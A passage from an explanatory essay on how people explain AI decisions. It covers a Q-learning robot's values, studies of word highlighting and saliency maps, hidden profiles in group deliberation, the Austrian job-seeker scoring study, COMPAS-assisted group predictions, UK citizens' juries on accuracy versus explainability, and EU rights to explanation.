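Suppose a robot waits in front of a boulder. The old value of waiting is 5, there is no immediate reward, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 8. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the new value is 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 7.2 − 5) = 5.22. If this happens many times, the value settles near 7.2. If moving forward has a value of −3, the robot waits.

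A human player in the same position might say, "I'm waiting for the boulder to pass so that it doesn't hit me." This fairly summarizes the robot's training, in which collisions led to low values, and predicts what the robot will do in familiar situations. But it does not describe how the robot decides. The robot compares a few stored numbers, without imagining a collision or planning to avoid one.

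The difference matters in unfamiliar situations. Someone who believed the player's reason would expect the robot to avoid boulders anywhere. But if a boulder appears where the robot never met one in training, the table may contain only the starting values for that situation, and the robot may walk into the boulder. The translation network could still give a sensible reason for the move, because it learned from people who usually had reasons for theirs.

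A language model's false account of its own addition has a similar origin.

### Marking the words that matter

People also provide reasons by marking text. For example, researchers ask online workers to mark the words in a film review that show whether it is positive or negative. They treat the marked words as the correct explanation and score an explanation method by how well the words it picks match them.

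Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the marks depend on who makes them and on the instructions. Three workers marked each of 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. Among workers with approval rates above 80% on the platform, 17% of the responses to the questions had no marks, even though the researchers had said in the instructions that they would reject such responses. Among workers with approval rates above 95%, only 1.7% had no marks, but some of the other responses were still obviously bad. Chiang and Lee therefore selected reliable workers by hand before comparing instructions.

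They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 4 words in a 20-word review, with 2 words in common. They agree on these 2 words and on the 14 that neither marked, so observed agreement is 16/20 = 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

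Chiang and Lee compared five explanation methods with the workers' marks. Three of them are enough to show the effect of the instructions. The gradient method measures how strongly a model's score responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. Integrated gradients add up such responses between a blank input and the real one. Occlusion blanks out each word and records how far the score moves. The results for the film reviews were:

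| Instruction to workers | Share of words marked | Kappa with gradient | Kappa with integrated gradients | Kappa with occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Mark words whose removal would make you less confident | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Mark parts of the text, following examples with long phrases | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

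Integrated gradients agreed with the workers more than the gradient method did under the second instruction, but less under the other two. The model and each method's ranking of the words were the same under all three. If agreement with the workers measured faithfulness, changing their instructions could not have changed which method was better. On the common-sense questions, gradient methods did better under every instruction, so the wording does not always matter this much.

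Even a score that never changed would measure only plausibility. The workers saw the correct answer and marked the evidence for it, which is a justification of the answer. They did not see what the model answered, let alone test it. Occlusion, which does test the model, agreed with them less than the gradient methods did, even when the workers tried to imagine removing each word. (Occlusion has its own weakness, since blanking out one word may have no effect if another word does the same job.)

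*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives an example of what such scores would penalise. A film-review classifier had learned from its training data to treat the names "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review. An explanation that highlighted these names would be faithful, but few people would mark them as evidence that a reviewer liked the film.

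### Reading explanations that machines produce

Nguyen also tested whether faithful highlights help people. Online workers read a film review with ten or twenty highlighted words and guessed the program's classification, which could be wrong. One method chose the words by deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect on the program's answer. The chosen words clearly affected its answer, since deleting words in order of effect, largest first, changed it after about 6% of them were gone, compared with 68% in random order.

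With these highlights, workers guessed correctly 87% of the time, compared with 52% when the highlighted words were random. The highlights helped most when the program was wrong, because workers could not then rely on their own reading of the review. For positive reviews that the program had called negative, highlighting ten well-chosen words raised the share of correct guesses from 36% to 78%. But when the program relied on words such as "quentin" and "clint", the highlights sometimes failed and most workers guessed wrong, because they could not use a reason that made no sense to them, even though it was the true one.

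In one study, saliency maps made people worse at identifying an image classifier's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that the classifier had mislabelled a picture, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the wrong label it had chosen from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the picture. There were two experiments, with 150 workers in total. In the second, which used the same 200 pictures for both groups and kept the groups separate, workers without the maps were right 73% of the time and workers with them 63%. In the first, accuracy was 81% without the maps and 73% with them.

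The maps did the most harm when the classifier had confused things that look alike (a fall from 84% to 66% in the second experiment) or relied on the background (59% to 41%). They seemed to help slightly when it had used only part of an object or labelled the wrong object, but these differences could be due to chance.

Four of the five options were random labels from a list of about a thousand, so workers could do well without knowing anything about the classifier, by choosing the label that best matched the picture. The maps may have distracted them from doing this. A map also shows only where to look. If a classifier labels a picture of a bathroom "shower curtain" when there is no curtain, the map can highlight the tiles without revealing that the classifier associates bathrooms with curtains. Shen and Huang add that the maps may have been inaccurate, particularly for pictures that the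 classifier got wrong.

The two studies used different comparisons as well as different materials. Nguyen compared good highlights with random ones, while Shen and Huang compared maps with no maps. The random highlights may have misled people, so highlights may help less than Nguyen's figures suggest.

### Training and the habit of seeing a person

A study by Ehsan and colleagues bears on whether people who know how AI works are harder to fool. They showed videos of the food-fetching robot to 96 students on an AI course and 53 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. One version of the robot gave human-sounding reasons, one only announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numbers from its table without labels. All three used the same table and made the same moves, so they differed only in what they displayed.

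Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, such as intelligence and friendliness. Overall, the odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for the robot that gave reasons as for the one that announced its moves. On every quality, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons, but the online workers clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness.

The students found the robot that showed numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many said they could use the numbers to find faults, although only a small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. The numbers could not have shown them why one action had a higher value than another. Some online workers were impressed because they could not understand the robot, including one who called it intelligent because its output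 was impossible to understand.

The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI, and the study recorded their impressions without testing what they had learned, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training people in AI. But it is strong evidence that impressions can come from the explanation alone, because the robots made the same decisions.

Many of these impressions were about character. Participants described the robot with reasons as a friend and wanted it to succeed. One person said that the announcing robot "knew what it was doing", and another thought that the robot with numbers was "trying very hard". People are used to explaining behaviour by what someone wants, believes or fears, and this usually works well for other people. It can also help them predict what a machine will do, as the boulder example shows. But it is a mistake to think that a machine has a motive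 just because that motive would explain its behaviour.

### Which errors a crowd can correct

A vote can correct many of the errors in these studies, such as one worker's random marks or misreading of a review. But it won't correct correlated errors, such as an assumption that most people share.

Suppose 70% of people interpret a robot's pause as caution, and each person has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong key when answering. About 66% of the answers will be "caution" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If the real cause is a delay in the robot's software, the majority of a group of five will wrongly answer "caution" 78% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 will do so more than 99.9% of the time. Adding people almost eliminates the effect of wrong key presses, but it also makes the majority almost certain to choose the shared mistake.

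Nisbett and Wilson report an experiment that shows how this can happen with real explanations. Participants read about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and measured how each fact affected the judgments. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, predicted how much such facts would influence them.

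| Judgment | Correlation between participants and observers | Correlation between participants and the real effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

These correlations are between group averages, so most individual errors had already cancelled out. The average was very accurate for intelligence, where people have a good idea of what ought to matter. For the other three judgments, the participants still agreed closely with the observers, but their shared view had little to do with what had influenced the participants.

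Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only five facts. Critics have also objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis found evidence that the participants had some access to their own reasoning. Still, the participants' agreement with observers shows why a second group cannot confirm the first group's explanations if both rely on the same general ideas. Observers asked to check the participants' reasons would have strongly supported all four sets of answers, including the three that were mostly wrong.

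Choosing people with different backgrounds helps only if their relevant assumptions differ. AI students and laypeople were both impressed by unlabelled numbers, though for different reasons, so combining the two groups would not have corrected the mistake. Asking people to write out the steps of their explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil did, could make them less sure of a wrong explanation, but it would not give them the right one.

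### What human reasons are still good for

An incorrect explanation of a model can still suggest a useful test. If a player says that the robot is waiting for a boulder to pass, a tester can remove the boulder and see whether the robot still waits. People could even use the winter break theory, which attributed a human habit to GPT-4, to decide what to change in an experiment. A crowd's varied explanations are more useful for finding tests than the most popular one alone.

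Marked words can also help researchers find a model's faults, as long as they aren't treated as the correct explanation. Researchers can compare the words people mark with the words whose removal changes the model's answer. If nobody marks a name like "quentin" but removing it changes the answer, its influence may be an accident of the training data. The model may have missed evidence if removing a word that everyone marks doesn't change its answer.

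People's mistakes also show what an explanation needs to include. In another of Nguyen's tests, a program sorted messages by whether they came from an online group about Christianity or one about atheism. One message was clearly from the atheism group, but the program chose Christianity with high confidence because of words such as "thank", "discussions" and "seminary". Workers who saw these words highlighted still guessed that the program had chosen atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that counted against the program's answer, such as "atheism" and "atheists". Readers would then see that the program had used these obvious clues but that other words had outweighed them.

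The explanation people need depends partly on what they want to do with it. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, some online workers valued the robot that announced its moves because they could check that it did what it said, while students wanted information that would help them repair a fault. These preferences do not show that an explanation is true, but a developer who ignores them may produce a true explanation that nobody can use.

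The same applies to Ana and her failed loan application. If the bank tells her only that her time at her address lowered her score, she may well assume that her income lowered it too, and spend a year trying to earn more before she applies again. With a good explanation, she would also learn that earning more would not have helped.

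## What group deliberation adds

When people vote on why a model did something, the count leaves out what led each of them to an answer. In a discussion, someone with rare knowledge, such as the woman who remembered where the dog photographs came from, can share it with the others. The others can also ask questions that expose gaps in an explanation, and the group can weigh reasons when no measurement can settle an issue.

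These benefits depend on people mentioning what they know, and they often fail to do so.

### Hidden profiles

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had 228 students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The students read descriptions of the candidates, handed the descriptions back, and then met in groups of four to decide.

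In some groups, everyone had read the full descriptions. In the others, each student had read about all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones. Each member knew a different two, so together the group knew all eight. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see the best option only by combining what they know. In one version, the partial descriptions made B look best to everyone. In another, they made B look best to two members and C look best to the other two.

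| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full descriptions | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Parts that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Parts that favoured B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

The researchers had warned the students that other members might have information they lacked. Even so, only seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between supporters of B and C to bring out more of the facts, but groups with that disagreement did no better.

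Part of the reason is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know has about a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good qualities than before, but hardly any more of the bad ones, although most had already read about the good ones.

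Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same habit in groups of three who had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member knew.

The 300 people whom Ana's bank refused could easily make this mistake. Nearly all of them know their own income, but only the former employee knows which years the training data came from. The organisers could ask everyone to write down what they know before anyone proposes a cause, and then start with the items that appear on only one list. Members should also keep their notes, since Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload and biased memory among the causes of failure. Telling the group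 that there is a right answer may also help. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that people are less likely to overlook what one member knows if they believe someone could demonstrate the answer. The cause of a refusal can be demonstrated, as long as somebody can test the proposals.

### Learning about a scoring system alone or together

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied how people with no technical training come to understand a scoring system meant to help Austria's public employment agency decide how to support job-seekers. Privacy objections halted the project in 2021, before the agency had used the system on real cases. Of the study's 43 participants, 12 worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups of three to five.

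The program is a logistic regression, a simple and long-established kind of statistical model. It adds up a weight for each of a job-seeker's characteristics, such as age, education and nationality, and converts the sum s into a chance of finding work:

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A sum of 0 gives a chance of 50%, and a sum of −1 gives 27%. Anyone who has the weights can see how much each characteristic counts.

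The researchers printed 36 questions about the program, each with a short answer, on separate sheets. The sheets had three levels of detail and covered the program's data and calculations, how counsellors would use it, and why the agency wanted it. Participants then had to say whether Harald, a fictional job-seeker, could correct his data, whether his chance of work was high, medium or low, what support he would get, and whether he could appeal. They also decided whether the agency should use the program.

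People who worked alone answered an average of 3.2 of the four questions correctly, while people in groups averaged 2.2. Those who worked alone often calculated Harald's exact chance, which no group did. People working alone also requested at least as many sheets as a whole group, and often read every sheet in a category without a break. In some groups, people lost their train of thought or gave up on finding the right sheet.

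This is weak evidence that discussion lowers performance. The researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, and 11 of the 12 who worked alone had been to university. Members of the same group also tended to score similarly (all five members of one group got everything right), so the 31 people in groups provide much less information than 31 independent results would.

Groups did better at discussing what the program would mean for people. In one group, a member read out two examples. The program gave a woman with a degree, who would work in IT, a 30% chance of a job. It gave a man with only compulsory schooling, who would work as a cleaner, a 52% chance. The group then noticed that the woman also lost points for the district she lived in. In groups that worked well, members read different sheets, told each other what they had found, and left the arithmetic to whoever was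 good at it.

This happened most among job counsellors and trainers who already knew and trusted each other. In two groups of job-seekers, some members stopped trying, and one said of a task, "I'm too stupid for that." So the people such a program would score contributed least, though they may know things about its effects that nobody else does.

After reading the sheets, 20 participants rated their understanding the same as before, 12 rated it higher and 11 lower, although many said it had improved. Schmude and colleagues think participants were now comparing what they knew with how much there was to know. Rozenblit and Keil's participants similarly became more modest when they had to explain how a zip works.

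### How groups changed their minds

Seven of the eight groups in the Austrian study decided against the program. In secret ballots before and after deliberation, 11 of the 31 members changed their votes, five from yes to no and six from no to yes.

In one group, three members favoured the program until one of them saw from the weights that it preferred men to women and counted duties of care only for women. All three then voted no. In the only group that accepted the program, most members opposed it at first. They were retired, so it would not affect them, and they had paid little attention to the weights. One member argued that a flawed program was still better than a counsellor who dislikes you, and the other three changed their votes. One did so only "because I want an overall solution", and another was still leaning towards no.

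Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, the tendency to put harmony before argument, because members were open about their doubts. They also note that the group given the weights relied heavily on one person, who might have argued just as persuasively for the program. But the others could check that person's reason on a printed sheet. The researchers suggest asking one member to argue the opposite case. Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave this role to a language model in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*.

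A group's decision can also differ from what most of its members think. One group of five job-seekers decided against the program, but three of the five voted for it in the secret ballot afterwards. Reports of a group's decision should therefore include the private votes too.

The sheets contained all the answers in this study, because the program was simple and researchers had already documented it. The study tested whether people could understand and use an existing explanation, not whether they could discover a new one. To discover how an undocumented model works, groups would have to propose causes and test them, which nobody asked these groups to do.

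### Groups that receive advice from a program

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used. Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone. The others worked in 92 groups of two or three and discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

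| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correlation between the believed and actual importance of each fact to COMPAS | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Groups followed COMPAS more often both when it was right (by 13 percentage points) and when it was wrong (by 15 points). COMPAS was right in about 57% of the cases, so the first increase raised the groups' accuracy by roughly 0.57 × 13, or 7 points, and the second lowered it by about 0.43 × 15, or 6 points. The net gain of about 1 point could easily be due to chance.

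In the chat records, many discussions began with the program's prediction, and some groups used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups relied on it. "Let's just go with the machine", one participant wrote. The prediction was on everyone's screen, so it had the same advantage as the facts that all of Stasser and Titus's students had read. Groups whose members differed more in how they judged defendants followed the program less, but they were no more accurate.

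Groups had one clear advantage, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were 1.8 points less accurate. Groups and individuals did not differ reliably on other measures of fairness.

Discussion did not noticeably improve people's understanding of COMPAS. The average correlation between people's ratings of the eight facts and the facts' real importance to the program was close to zero both with and without discussion, where 1 would be a perfect match. But participants' task was to judge defendants, and they had seen only 14 of the program's predictions before rating the facts, too few to separate the effects of eight facts. A group that set out to explain COMPAS and could choose its own test cases might do much better.

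### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in the UK considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They met for five days, questioned expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios, in which an AI system diagnosed strokes, matched donated kidneys with patients, chose job applicants to interview, or decided which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure. The description of the last scenario comes from HeRC, a health research centre that helped to run the juries.

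For each scenario, the jurors chose between three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning from start to finish. Another was as accurate as an expert and could show which facts mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes of all 36 jurors:

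| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons explain the differences. In the medical scenarios, they thought accuracy would save lives and prevent wasted kidneys. One juror compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where people care about having won, not about the order of the balls. In recruitment, they doubted there was a single best person for the job, so accuracy mattered less, and an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help offenders change and let people challenge decisions based on biased data. Some jurors replied that human decisions are often biased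 too.

An opinion poll would have recorded the preferences without these reasons. But the jurors voted on each scenario only after discussing it, so the results do not show how much the discussion changed their views. The 36 votes also came from only two discussions. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. The witnesses for the other scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts, and nobody spoke as a rejected applicant or an offender.

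The jurors' choice was partly artificial. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the options clear, and van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. McGrath (2021) argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* that other measures and other forms of explanation might have changed the findings. For example, a rejected applicant might be satisfied with a behavioural explanation, but the jurors could not choose a highly accurate system that came with one.

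### Recording what colleagues did with the advice

People in an organisation can also exchange reasons without meeting. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes "social transparency", in which a system shows how people treated its earlier advice. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) summarises this record as who did what, when and why, and gives the example of a program that suggests prices to salespeople.

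Suppose the program suggests €100 per licence for a customer. Next to the suggestion, the salesperson sees that a colleague rejected the same price in March because the customer had just lost half its budget. The program may not have taken that into account. The note doesn't explain how the program arrived at €100, but it helps explain the price the customer eventually paid, since people and the program set that price together. None of this requires changing the program or looking inside it.

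Notes of this kind could also help with hidden profiles. Everyone can see a fact on the screen that only one colleague knew, even if that colleague forgets to mention it. At Ana's bank, a loan officer might have written that a hospital nurse had moved for a permanent post and had since repaid every instalment. Several such notes would give the bank a reason to test how its model treats recent moves.

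The evidence for the idea is still thin. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people who use or develop AI about an imagined system, so they learned what people expected to find useful, not whether decisions improved. Coworkers' notes could also spread mistakes. If the first officer overrules the model for a bad reason and 10 others copy the decision, the screen will show 11 people in agreement. The studies of choice blindness also suggest that the reasons people write down may not be the real ones.

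### Finding a cause and deciding what people are owed

Whether Ana's address lowered her score is a question of fact. If it did, a jury of 18 that blamed only her income would be wrong, even if the jurors were unanimous.

No test can establish which explanation the bank owes her. It could give her the model's weights, tell her what change would have got her the loan, or defend its use of her address. The right choice depends on what she needs the explanation for and on its downsides for the bank and its other customers. A group's reasons matter more here, and so does its membership, because a rejected applicant and a bank manager may see different downsides. Facts still matter, because the juries would have had nothing to trade off if a fully explainable model were just as accurate.

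EU law partly determines what an explanation must contain. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria, describes how a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the assessment had used and how. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", not merely plausible ones. The customer must also be able to understand it, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

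Under this ruling, Ana's bank could tell her that three years at her address would have been enough to get her the loan. This would be a behavioural explanation, not a justification. If the bank claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much Ana could see. People who pooled such explanations would have much better evidence than OpenSCHUFA's donors, who had only their records and scores.

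Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, played in a decision. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment has postponed the date for such systems to 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay concerns the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the amendment may not have postponed the right itself. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether someone like Ana can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.
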